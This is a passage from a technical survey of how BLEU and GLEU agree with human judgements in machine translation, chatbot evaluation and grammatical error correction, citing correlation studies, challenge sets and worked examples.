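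They also generated paraphrases automatically for seven language pairs. The best method raised the average tau from 0.215 to 0.232, while the best metrics in that year's WMT competition averaged 0.333. This method chose words partly at random, and its paraphrases were the least faithful of those that people rated, scoring 85.0 out of 100 compared with 95.2 for the human paraphrases. On the 500 German sentences, its paraphrases still gave a slightly higher tau (0.069) than the human ones. Using ten or twenty paraphrases instead of five brought no further gain.

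Differences between the two experiments probably explain some of the gap. Dreyer and Marcu used independent translations instead of paraphrases, and they correlated scores across different source sentences, so a metric could raise its correlation by separating easy sentences from hard ones. HTER also counts changed words, which may favor a metric based on word overlap. The tau figures measure performance on the harder task of choosing between two translations of the same sentence, where extra references helped only a little.

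The style of the reference also affects how well BLEU agrees with human judgement. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) point out in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that translators often follow the source's word order and phrasing, so BLEU gives higher scores to systems that do the same than to systems that write more naturally. They asked linguists to paraphrase the English–German references from WMT's 2019 competition as much as possible. With the paraphrased references, Kendall's tau between BLEU's ranking of 22 systems and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 2018 data, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

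The paraphrases changed which n-grams matched. With the ordinary reference, the most frequent 4-gram match in the best system's output was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for a 7.5-magnitude earthquake. Adding references did not have the same effect as replacing them. When Freitag and colleagues combined two ordinary translations with two paraphrases, tau was only 0.75, because the paraphrases added few matches to those from the ordinary translations.

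They measured only the effect on system rankings. With the paraphrased reference, the best system's BLEU score fell from 43.6 to 15.1. At that level, many single sentences would have no matching 4-gram, so a reference that improves system rankings could make unsmoothed sentence scores even less useful.

### Every word counts the same

BLEU gives every matching word the same credit, whatever it contributes to the meaning. Suppose the reference is "do not take more than two tablets a day":

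| Candidate | Effect on meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| do not take more than 2 tablets a day | none | 0.60 |
| do not take more than ten tablets a day | five times the dose | 0.60 |
| do not take more than two tablets per day | none | 0.75 |
| do take more than two tablets a day | the opposite | 0.77 |

Replacing "two" with "2" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing it with "ten", because neither matches "two". Leaving out "not" lowers the score slightly less than replacing "a" with "per", although it turns a warning into dangerous advice. Doddington's NIST metric gives more weight to rare n-grams, which can help with names and numbers, but rarity is a poor guide to the importance of "not", which is one of the most common words in English.

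Caglayan and colleagues measured how much individual words affect BLEU, using 5,000 images with five human-written captions each. They treated the first caption as a system's output and scored it against the other four, which gave an overall BLEU score of 19.95. They then replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with a meaningless placeholder. The last column shows the fall in BLEU divided by the share of words replaced.

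| Word replaced | Share of all words | Fall in BLEU | Fall per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.61% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| standing | 0.88% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| sitting | 1.06% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| man | 1.21% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| a | 16.7% | 10.75 | 0.64 |
| Random content words | 16.7% | 6.32 | 0.38 |

Removing "a" lowers BLEU far more than removing "people", mainly because "a" occurs 27 times as often. Per occurrence, removing either word lowers the score by about the same amount. Replacing "a" lowers BLEU more than replacing an equal number of random content words. This is probably because people describe the same picture with different nouns and verbs, so many of the content words matched nothing to begin with.

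Changing every "woman" to "man" made each of those captions wrong, yet BLEU for the whole test set fell by only 0.33 points, which would be easy to overlook. In a single caption, the same change could lower the score a lot, but no more than a harmless synonym in the same place would.

A caption made of common words can also score well even if it contains almost no information. Caglayan and colleagues used the sentence "A man is playing" as the caption for all 670 videos in a test set and got a BLEU score of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a leading captioning system. Each video had up to 41 reference captions, which gave the sentence many chances to match.

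### Pairs with a known error

ACES is a much larger collection of test cases. Its latest published version, described in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025), contains 36,476 examples from 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a worse one with a particular error. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher, and a tie counts as a failure.

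The results are reported as a version of Kendall's tau, which converts directly into the share of examples passed. The table gives that share in the 2023 evaluation for BLEU, the character-based metric chrF, and CometKiwi, a neural metric that compares the translation with the source and uses no reference.

| Error in the worse translation | BLEU | chrF | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 87% | 82% | 77% |
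| Missing content | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| Wrong number, name, date, unit or invented word | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Too specific, such as "BMW" for "car" | 8% | 15% | 88% |
| Too general, such as "vehicle" for "car" | 7% | 20% | 80% |
| Conflict with real-world knowledge | 12% | 35% | 79% |
| Wrong but similar language | 83% | 85% | 35% |

BLEU detects most additions and omissions, and it is far better than CometKiwi at rejecting text in the wrong language. But it does much worse than guessing on several errors of meaning because of how Moghe and colleagues built the examples. To make a translation too specific or too general, they changed one noun in the reference. The good translation is a paraphrase that shares fewer words with the reference, so an overlap metric will nearly always score the wrong sentence higher.

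For names and numbers they varied this difficulty in three steps. One reference reads "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". In the wrong translations, "Garza" replaces "Madonna". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, unsmoothed BLEU gives these scores:

| Level | Good translation | Wrong translation | BLEU, good | BLEU, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference with "however" moved to the front | The same sentence with "Garza" | 0.72 | 0.50 |
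| 2 | Reference with "however" moved to the front | Reference with "Garza" | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 3 | "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though" | Reference with "Garza" | 0 | 0.70 |

The error, a wrong name, is the same at every level. BLEU scores the translation with the right name much higher when the two translations are otherwise identical, only slightly higher at the second level, and much lower at the third. A test that only inserts errors into otherwise identical sentences would therefore make BLEU look much more reliable than it is.

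Neural metrics that use a reference have a milder form of this weakness. Moghe and colleagues found that these metrics lost accuracy more steeply over the three levels than metrics without a reference did. So the problem comes partly from relying on a reference, and exact word matching makes it worse.

The percentages do not estimate how often BLEU fails in practice. Most of the examples are artificial, and the number in each category depends on how many the researchers could make, not on how common the error is. When they made more than 1,000 examples of one kind of error, they kept a random 1,000. In real output, the better translation is often also closer to the reference, and BLEU then scores it higher.

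### A real system with high BLEU and poor ratings

Sometimes the disagreement affects a whole system. Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith (2015), in *An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements*, entered a system in a competition to translate Korean patents into Japanese. Its BLEU score was 85.23, compared with 69.22 for the organisers' baseline. Five people then compared the two systems' translations of each sentence. The system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all sentences, came to −17.75. The team also submitted a copy of the baseline, which should have scored about 0 and got +3.50, so the loss was well beyond the difference between two nearly identical systems.

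In one sentence, the two translations differed only in how they wrote *sorezore*, the Japanese word for "each". Tan and colleagues' system used the Chinese characters found in patents, as the reference did, and got a BLEU score of 64.03. The baseline spelled the word phonetically and scored 43.29, yet the judges preferred the baseline's version. The judges were crowd workers without expertise in patents, and a patent translator might have chosen the other version, so some of the disagreement may come from the judges rather than BLEU.

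Expertise matters less in another sentence, which gives a melting point of 89.9 °C and a crystallisation temperature of 72 °C. The system's translation gave 72 °C as the melting point, and all five judges preferred the baseline. BLEU also scored the baseline higher, but only by 58.8 to 53.3. The spelling of one word had changed the score almost four times as much as mixing up these two temperatures did.

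## Correlation studies in machine translation

To estimate how often BLEU misjudges the output of real systems, researchers score many translations with it and compare the scores with human ratings of the same translations. The first such study found a correlation of 0.99 for whole systems. Later studies have found values as low as −0.43, and the correlations for single sentences are weaker than those for whole systems.

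### The five systems of 2002

Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the scores of English-speaking judges for three translation programs and two human translators. The wide gap between the programs and the humans doesn't fully explain this, because the correlation over the three programs alone is almost exactly 1. In BLEU, the middle program scored 0.030 above the worst and 0.010 below the best. The judges put the same two gaps at 0.326 and 0.114 on their five-point scale, so the first gap is about three times the second by both measures. However, three points can fall on a line by luck.

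The Chinese-speaking judges found no significant difference between the two human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Their BLEU scores, however, differed by 0.064, more than twice the gap between the worst program and the middle one. This was consistent with the clear difference found by the English-speaking judges, who rated only readability and fluency and did not consider the source text.

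Papineni and colleagues also had human ratings for 250 individual translations, but they reported no sentence-level correlation.

### Systems built in different ways

Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 how much a system-level correlation can depend on a single entry. They used seven entries from NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation. Six were statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most were tuned on BLEU. Over these six, R² (the square of Pearson's correlation) between BLEU and human ratings was 0.87 for adequacy and 0.74 for fluency. Adding the seventh entry, which ranked first in the human evaluation but sixth by BLEU score, lowered these figures to 0.14 and 0.002.

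Since English speakers had edited the seventh entry's output, it was not a fair example of machine translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second test with Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules. They compared its French–English output with that of two statistical systems. They trained one on all the European Parliament debates they had, 14 to 15 million words in each language. They trained the other on only 1/64 of that text, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency, and they rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score implied.

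The test sentences also came from the parliamentary debates. A statistical system trained on those debates learns the translators' habitual phrases, which match the reference, while a rule-based program lacks this advantage. Three systems and one language pair are weak evidence, but the Chinese evaluation of 2008 found the same bias.

### The first comparison on single sentences at WMT

WMT began to check metrics on single sentences in 2008. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) used 6,400 human rankings, each of five translations of one sentence. They split the rankings into pairs, dropped the pairs the judge ranked as ties, and counted how often a metric gave the preferred translation a higher score. A metric got no credit for giving both translations the same score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

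They published sentence-level results for two variants of BLEU, but not for ordinary BLEU. One variant also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. The other replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, before counting n-grams. The table gives results for translation into English, with METEOR and the best sentence-level metric, which combines many others, for comparison.

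| Metric | Spearman correlation for systems | Sentence pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.61 | not reported |
| BLEU with synonyms and stems | 0.61 | 50.5% |
| BLEU on parts of speech | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| METEOR, tuned on rankings | 0.81 | 51.2% |
| Best combination | 0.68 | 56.2% |

BLEU computed on parts of speech had one of the higher system-level correlations but did worse than guessing on single sentences, probably because it often gave both translations the same score. The synonym version did no better than guessing, which suggests that a list of synonyms is not enough to fix n-gram matching. The system-level averages make the metrics look somewhat better than they were, because they leave out Spanish–English news, where most metrics correlated negatively with human judgements.

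The judges often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. When two judges compared the same pair of translations and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 57.8% of the time. A judge who saw the same pair again gave the same answer 69.1% of the time. Random answers would agree a third of the time. Inconsistency in the human rankings must therefore account for part of the metrics' poor agreement with them.

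### A review of 284 correlations

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers ask whether a quick measurement, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, can stand in for the patient's health. In June 2017 Reiter searched the titles in the main archive of computational linguistics papers for a fixed list of terms. To be included, a study had to report a standard correlation coefficient between ordinary BLEU and human evaluation and cover at least five systems or five texts.

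Reiter called correlations of 0.85 or above high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and those below 0.70 low, using thresholds that also came from medicine. For machine translation, most system-level correlations were medium or high, while those for individual texts were poor. In natural language generation, where a program writes text from data or other input instead of translating it, both kinds were poor. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a quick check while developing translation systems, but not on individual texts, outside translation, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

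The thresholds are harsh for single texts. If two judges' ratings of the same sentences correlate at only 0.46, as in the study that Mutton and colleagues cite, a second human judge's correlation with the first would also be classed as low.

The system-level results varied widely even for one task. Every WMT competition from 2007 to 2016 compared BLEU with human rankings of German–English and English–German news translation:

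| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The figures are Spearman correlations up to 2013 and Pearson correlations after that, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. But the formula for BLEU stayed the same throughout, and the change of statistic can't explain a fall from 0.83 to 0.22 in only one translation direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, lowered the correlations in most years up to 2012. By 2016 few such systems took part, and judges mostly ranked them below the statistical ones.

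Reiter also objected to the human evaluations. In nearly all of them, people gave ratings or rankings in an artificial setting. Only one paper correlated systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative.

### How one bad system can raise a correlation

After neural systems replaced statistical ones, BLEU's system-level correlations with human judgement looked much better. In the 2019 competition, its correlation for English–German reached 0.97 over 22 systems. Mathur and colleagues found that much of this figure was due to two very weak systems. Nearly every metric can separate a terrible system from the rest, and such outliers inflate Pearson's correlation.

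To decide which systems were outliers, they looked only at the human scores. A standard deviation would be a poor yardstick, since an outlier inflates it, so they used the median. For a system with human score s,

z = (s − median) / MAD

where MAD is 1.483 times the median distance of the scores from their median. They removed any system for which z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. Looking at human scores alone matters, because a system that BLEU merely scores wrongly stays in the sample. Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained outliers.

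The table compares BLEU with chrF and YiSi-1, which uses a neural language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The human scores are direct assessments, typically 1,500 to 2,500 per system where enough annotators were available.

| Language pair | BLEU: all systems | BLEU: no outliers | chrF: all | chrF: no outliers | YiSi-1: all | YiSi-1: no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
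| English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all twelve pairs | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For English–German, the three metrics look equally good when all systems are included, but BLEU falls clearly behind when the outliers are removed. The correlation for a second implementation of BLEU in the same data drops from 0.92 to 0.42, and the correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, drops from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2's high correlation came entirely from its low score for one obviously bad system.

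Outlier systems account for part of BLEU's high system-level correlation with human judgement, but most of the agreement remains without them. Removing them lowers the mean correlation only from 0.90 to 0.84. The correlation falls in ten of the twelve language pairs, often slightly, and rises in two. For Gujarati–English, BLEU had scored the weak system too high, so removing that system hides a real error.

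When only four closely matched systems are compared, the correlation between BLEU and human judgement is mostly chance. For German–English, the correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems.

Developers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one. Mathur and colleagues tested how well metrics answer this on 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed no significant difference, human judges found a significant difference in half of those pairs. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to three points on its 100-point scale, judges found no significant difference in more than half. Even at three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Published improvements were typically one or two points, and judges confirmed gains in that range only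 about half the time. The other metrics had related weaknesses, and all five metrics in the comparison shared more than half of any one metric's wrong decisions.

### Recent competitions

Neural metrics have since widened their lead over BLEU in most comparisons. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Ghanaian languages, notes that BLEU was among the metrics that agreed least with expert ratings in WMT's 2022 competition, which covered four kinds of text. It still reports BLEU scores so that readers can compare them with earlier work on African languages.

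The next table repeats the BLEU figures for 2023 and 2025 and adds a chrF result from 2026. The statistics differ, so neither the rows nor the columns can be compared directly.

| Competition and human method | Metric | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, English–German, MQM | BLEU | 0.917 (Pearson) | 0.192 (Pearson) |
| 2025, ESA and MQM | BLEU | 0.770 (soft pairwise accuracy) | 0.543 (accuracy with tie calibration) |
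| 2026, eight language directions | chrF | 0.890 (soft pairwise accuracy) | 0.601 (correlation of score differences) |

The 2025 results, reported by Lavie and colleagues, cover sixteen language pairs: English into thirteen languages, from Czech and Japanese to Bhojpuri and Maasai, plus Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese. Annotators used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the rest. Large language models acting as judges were best at ranking systems. Surprisingly, the top three places on individual passages went to YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which, like YiSi-1, measures similarity in meaning. None of the three had learned from human ratings, and chrF only counts shared runs of characters.

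Lavie and colleagues say that this needs further analysis. One possible reason is that, to avoid paying annotators to rate near-identical translations, they kept only the half of the passages on which the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF. This removed the passages where chrF found the smallest differences. Another possible reason is that language models sometimes answer in the wrong language or add unwanted text. In the ACES test cases, overlap metrics detected translations into a wrong but similar language far more often than the neural metric CometKiwi did.

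*Hy-MT3* quotes the official 2026 results, in which all the evaluators built on large language models clearly outperformed chrF and two versions of the neural metric COMET. The best of them reached 0.924 for systems, against 0.890 for chrF. According to WMT (2026), participants could also use the translation instructions for each passage, which specified details such as formality and style. A language model can read these instructions, but an overlap metric can reflect them only as far as the reference follows them.

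The 2026 statistic gives most weight to pairs with a large difference in quality, so ChrF's score of 0.601 for passages does not necessarily show a large improvement over BLEU's 0.192 from 2023. Suppose judges rate one translation 20 points above the other in one pair, and 1 point above in nine other pairs. If a metric gives differences of the same sizes but gets the direction wrong in four of the nine close pairs, it orders only 60% of the pairs correctly. Its correlation with the judges is still (400 + 5 − 4) / 409, or 0.98, when each pair is counted once in each direction to make the mean difference zero. A metric can therefore do well on this statistic by detecting bad translations, even if it is nearly useless for choosing between two good ones.

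### How much the measurement itself is to blame

Noisy human scores lower every metric's correlation, so the raw figures make BLEU look worse than it is. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that two judges are equally reliable and that their errors are independent of each other and of the metric's errors. Then

correlation with one judge = correlation with error-free scores × √(correlation between the judges)

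In the study that Mutton and colleagues cite, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.25, and the correlation between the two judges who agreed least was 0.46. Correcting for noise in the judges' scores raises these figures most if every pair of judges agreed only at 0.46. BLEU's correlation with error-free scores would then be 0.25/√0.46, or 0.37, and a single judge's would be √0.46, or 0.68. The correction raises both figures by the same factor, so BLEU's correlation remains just over half the human one.

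The same reasoning applies to pairs of translations. If the recorded human preference is wrong in one pair out of five, a perfect metric would agree with the record only 80% of the time. Smoothed BLEU agreed with the record on 62% of the into-English pairs from 2012 and 2013, so its true accuracy would be about 70%, because 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. On the 2014 data, smoothed BLEU scored about 64% and the best metric 69%. Under the same assumption, their true accuracies would be 74% and 82%, a gap of eight percentage points instead of five. Noise in the human preferences therefore makes BLEU look less accurate than it is, but it also makes the gap between BLEU and better metrics look smaller.

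The error rate of one in five is only an assumption, and real errors are not spread evenly: judges make more mistakes when two translations are close in quality, where metrics are also less accurate. The data used by Song and colleagues allow a more direct check because they exclude pairs on which too few judges agreed. Standard smoothed BLEU still had a tau of only 0.212 on these data.

Ties complicate the newer figures more than the older ones. A baseline of 0.5 is wrong for BLEU's 2025 accuracy of 0.543, because judges can tie. In the English–German data from 2022, judges tied 53% of the pairs. A metric that orders every pair at random gets half of the remaining 47% right, an accuracy of 0.235, while a metric that declares every pair a tie scores 0.53. Tie calibration allows something close to the second strategy, because it treats two scores as equal when they differ by less than a threshold,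 chosen to give the best accuracy. How far 0.543 is above the score of an uninformative metric therefore depends on how many ties the judges gave that year. Older data avoid this problem because the organisers left out human ties, and smoothed BLEU produces so few ties that the rule for handling them hardly matters.

Grouping can distort a sentence-level correlation as well. Some references use common phrases and others use rare ones, so BLEU scores vary from sentence to sentence for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. Here is a constructed case with two translations of each of two sentences:

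| | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, worse translation | 0.10 | 80 |
| Sentence 1, better translation | 0.20 | 90 |
| Sentence 2, worse translation | 0.50 | 40 |
| Sentence 2, better translation | 0.60 | 50 |

BLEU picks the better translation for both sentences. But across all four translations, Pearson's correlation is −0.88, because the first sentence has an unusual reference and easy content. The 2023 figure of 0.192 was also calculated across all passages, so a similar effect may have lowered it. This effect can't explain BLEU's weakness in general, because the tau values from 2012 to 2014 are also low, and they are based only on comparisons between translations of the same sentence.

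After these corrections, BLEU still agrees with the same judges on the same sentences less often than other metrics do. Noise explains why even a good metric falls far short of perfect agreement, and ties and grouping make some published numbers hard to interpret, but none of the three explains this gap.

### BLEU as a judge of chatbot answers

The strongest evidence for BLEU comes from outside translation, where Reiter's review had found its results poor. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether BLEU could replace a reward model, a neural network that learns from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. They took 889 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. They left out ties and very short or very long texts. No reference answers existed, so they had other language models write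 them, then scored each chatbot's answer with smoothed BLEU.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion parameters) | 76.7% |
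| Larger reward model (27 billion parameters) | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Either way, BLEU comes close. With 889 comparisons, the sampling error on each percentage is about three points, so the test is barely large enough to distinguish BLEU from the smaller reward model. The test applies BLEU to individual texts, a use that BLEU's designers warned against.

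Users tend to prefer longer answers, and BLEU's brevity penalty also favours them. Length accounts for a good part of the agreement between BLEU and users, but BLEU with five references still beats the length rule by 9.1 percentage points, while the larger reward model beats it by 12.5. BLEU's precision and brevity penalty each did worse alone than together.

Several things make this task easier than choosing between two translations of a sentence. An answer can run to hundreds of words and so contain hundreds of 4-grams, which lets accidental mismatches partly cancel, much as they do when BLEU pools many sentences. A single good reference already gives more than 72%, so having five helps less than one might expect. The quality of the reference matters more. With a reference from a very small model, BLEU did worse than a rule based only on length.

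Chatbot answers also probably differ more from each other than translations do. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shares the two language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. A chatbot that ignores half of such a request or gets the number wrong will miss many of the reference's n-grams. Two good translations of one sentence usually contain the same facts in slightly different words, so their BLEU scores differ mainly because of wording.

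BLEU also does poorly where wording varies freely but the content has to be exact. Chang and colleagues analysed 18,219 comparisons by subject, with Claude's answers as the references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but performed poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways. Gemini's references worked less well than Claude's, possibly because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers on average, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long.

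They then trained language models with BLEU as the reward. A model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made the answers with higher BLEU scores more likely. They repeated the procedure with the smaller reward model and compared the results by average score on four tests in which another language model graded the answers.

| Model | Before training | Trained with BLEU | Trained with reward model |
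|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with random rewards raised the first model's score only to 35.3 and made the second model worse, so the gains come from the information in BLEU. But much of the improvement may be due to the reference answers. When Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the references directly, for the same number of steps, it reached 45.8.

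Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model version outright in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred the BLEU version outright less often. The two annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. In the 2008 translation rankings, kappa between judges was 0.37.

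## GLEU in grammatical error correction

In grammatical error correction (GEC), unlike in translation, the source already contains most of the reference, so a system can get a high BLEU score without correcting anything. Chollampatt and Ng give the example "The weekly quizzes in this course makes it challenging and fun", where the reference only changes "makes" to "make". A system that returns this sentence unchanged matches 11 of 12 tokens, counting the full stop, and scores 0.735 on BLEU.

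In 2015, Napoles and colleagues measured how much this distorts BLEU scores. They took the output of twelve systems from CoNLL-2014, a competition in correcting student essays, and added the uncorrected essays as a thirteenth entry. Three native English speakers ranked the outputs, giving 28,146 pairwise comparisons. The uncorrected essays ranked second by BLEU but fifth by the judges, and the judges' top system ranked eleventh by BLEU. Pearson's correlation between BLEU and the human scores was −0.125, although the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.81.

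Whether BLEU correlates negatively with human rankings of GEC systems depends on the judges. In 2015, Roman Grundkiewicz and colleagues collected a second set of human rankings for the same systems. Choshen and Abend (2018) compared a smoothed BLEU with both sets in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*. Its Spearman correlation was −0.126 with the first set and 0.455 with the second. It is therefore uncertain how badly BLEU ranks GEC systems, but its high score for an uncorrected sentence follows directly from the formula.

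### Subtracting what should have changed

GLEU keeps BLEU's structure and adds a deduction. It counts the n-grams that the candidate shares with the reference, then subtracts those that the candidate kept from the source although the reference changed them. For an n-gram g, let R(g) be the number of times that the candidate and the reference share it, which is the lower of its two counts. Let S(g) be the same number for the candidate and the source. The precision for n-grams of length n in the 2016 version is

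pₙ = Σ [R(g) − max(0, S(g) − R(g))] / number of n-grams in the candidate

GLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams in the candidate. The geometric mean, the brevity penalty and the pooling of counts over a test set come from BLEU.

In the quiz example, GLEU penalizes the unchanged sentence twice for every n-gram that contains "makes", because the n-gram fails to match the reference and also counts as an uncorrected error. Chollampatt and Ng compare this sentence with a system output that replaces "makes" with "making", which is just as ungrammatical. The table adds a third output, which fixes the error by making the subject singular.

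| Output | Grammatical? | Precisions | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quizzes … makes" (unchanged) | no | 10/12, 7/11, 4/10, 1/9 | 0.392 |
| "quizzes … making" | no | 11/12, 9/11, 7/10, 5/9 | 0.735 |
| "quiz … makes" | yes | 9/12, 5/11, 1/10, −2/9 | undefined |

"Making" does not occur in the source, so GLEU deducts nothing for its n-grams and equals BLEU. The score nearly doubles although the sentence is no better. Chollampatt and Ng concede that one could defend this as partial credit for finding the error, but they object that language learners are the main users of such systems, and a metric that rewards a wrong correction encourages developers to give learners false advice.

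The third output does worst. It keeps "makes", which is now correct, but the reference contains "make", so GLEU counts the verb as an uncorrected error. "Quiz" prevents further matches. The deductions outnumber the 4-gram matches, which makes the count −2, and a negative number has no logarithm. Even if a program raised the count to 1, the score would be only 0.25, below that of the uncorrected sentence.

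The deduction also makes zero counts more common. One wrong word can bring BLEU to zero in a sentence of up to seven tokens. GLEU drops to zero when the deductions cancel the matches. An uncorrected error in the middle of a sentence prevents four 4-grams from matching and leads GLEU to deduct four more, so one error can bring the score to zero in a sentence of up to eleven tokens. For single sentences, the GLEU program replaces a zero count with one, according to Chollampatt and Ng. A candidate with no 4-gram matches left after the deductions then scores the same as a candidate with one match left.

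### Why the program draws references at random

The 2015 formula gave double credit for correct changes and multiplied the deduction for uncorrected errors by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 gave a Pearson correlation of 0.542 with the human scores, and a weight of 0.1 gave only 0.200. The best version therefore gave extra credit for correcting errors but did not penalise leaving them uncorrected.

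The weight also had to increase with the number of references. With more references, more of the source's n-grams occur in at least one of them, so fewer count as errors and the deduction shrinks. In *GLEU Without Tuning*, Napoles and colleagues removed the weight and stopped combining references. Their program picks one reference at random for each sentence, computes the score for the whole test set, repeats this 500 times and reports the mean. The Pearson correlation stayed about the same, at 0.549, while the Spearman correlation fell from 0.555 to 0.401.

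This procedure causes trouble when two references correct an error in different ways. Chollampatt and Ng use the source "The senior student who failed have to retake the course next year". One reference has "student … has" and the other "students … have". The formula gives these scores:

| Output | Against "student … has" | Against "students … have" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| student … has (correct) | 1 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
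| students … have (correct) | 0.29 | 1 | 0.64 |
| students … has (wrong) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| student … have (unchanged) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The ungrammatical mixture scores higher than both correct answers. Each correct answer gets full marks against one reference but a very low score against the other, where GLEU deducts for its remaining source word as an uncorrected error. The mixture has one wrong word against either reference, but that word is not in the source, so GLEU makes no such deduction. Scoring each output against its closest reference would put the correct answers first. BLEU, which accepts matches from any reference, would also put them first, scoring each correct answer 1 and the mixture 0.97.

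Random sampling also adds noise. In Chollampatt and Ng's run, the two correct answers scored 0.661 and 0.656, somewhat different from the values the formula predicts. They found that this variation grew with the number of references and led to large differences in the correlations.

### A reversed brevity penalty

The 2015 paper prints the brevity penalty as exp(1 − c/r) instead of BLEU's exp(1 − r/c), where c and r are the lengths of the candidate and reference. The factor is therefore greater than 1 whenever the candidate is shorter than the reference. A candidate half as long as its reference would have its score multiplied by 1.65 instead of 0.37.

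Chollampatt and Ng report that the public code contained the same mistake until 10 June 2017, and that the mistake led earlier studies to incorrect conclusions. The correlations of 0.542 from 2015 and 0.549 from May 2016 predate the correction, as do Napoles and colleagues' results on averaging from November 2016.

If a system's output is 2% too short, the faulty factor is 1.02 and the correct one is 0.98, which changes a score of about 0.58 by 0.023. All thirteen entries in Chollampatt and Ng's data score roughly between 0.54 and 0.61, so the mistake could move a system across a third of the range.

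With the corrected code and the second set of human rankings, Chollampatt and Ng found no good evidence that GLEU ranks systems better than MaxMatch (M²), the official metric of CoNLL-2014. M² works with edits, such as "replace *makes* with *make*". It computes the precision P and recall R of a system's edits against those in the reference, then combines them so that precision counts for more:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

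The mixture "students … has" makes two edits, and only one of them is in the closest reference, so its precision is 1/2. Its recall is 1 and its score is 0.56, while both correct answers score 1.

GLEU had the higher Pearson correlation with the human scores, 0.691 against 0.623, but M² had the higher Spearman correlation, 0.687 against 0.407. GLEU's lead in Pearson correlation was not significant (p = 0.35) and depended on one very weak system. Without that system, GLEU's Pearson correlation was 0.500 and M²'s was 0.593.

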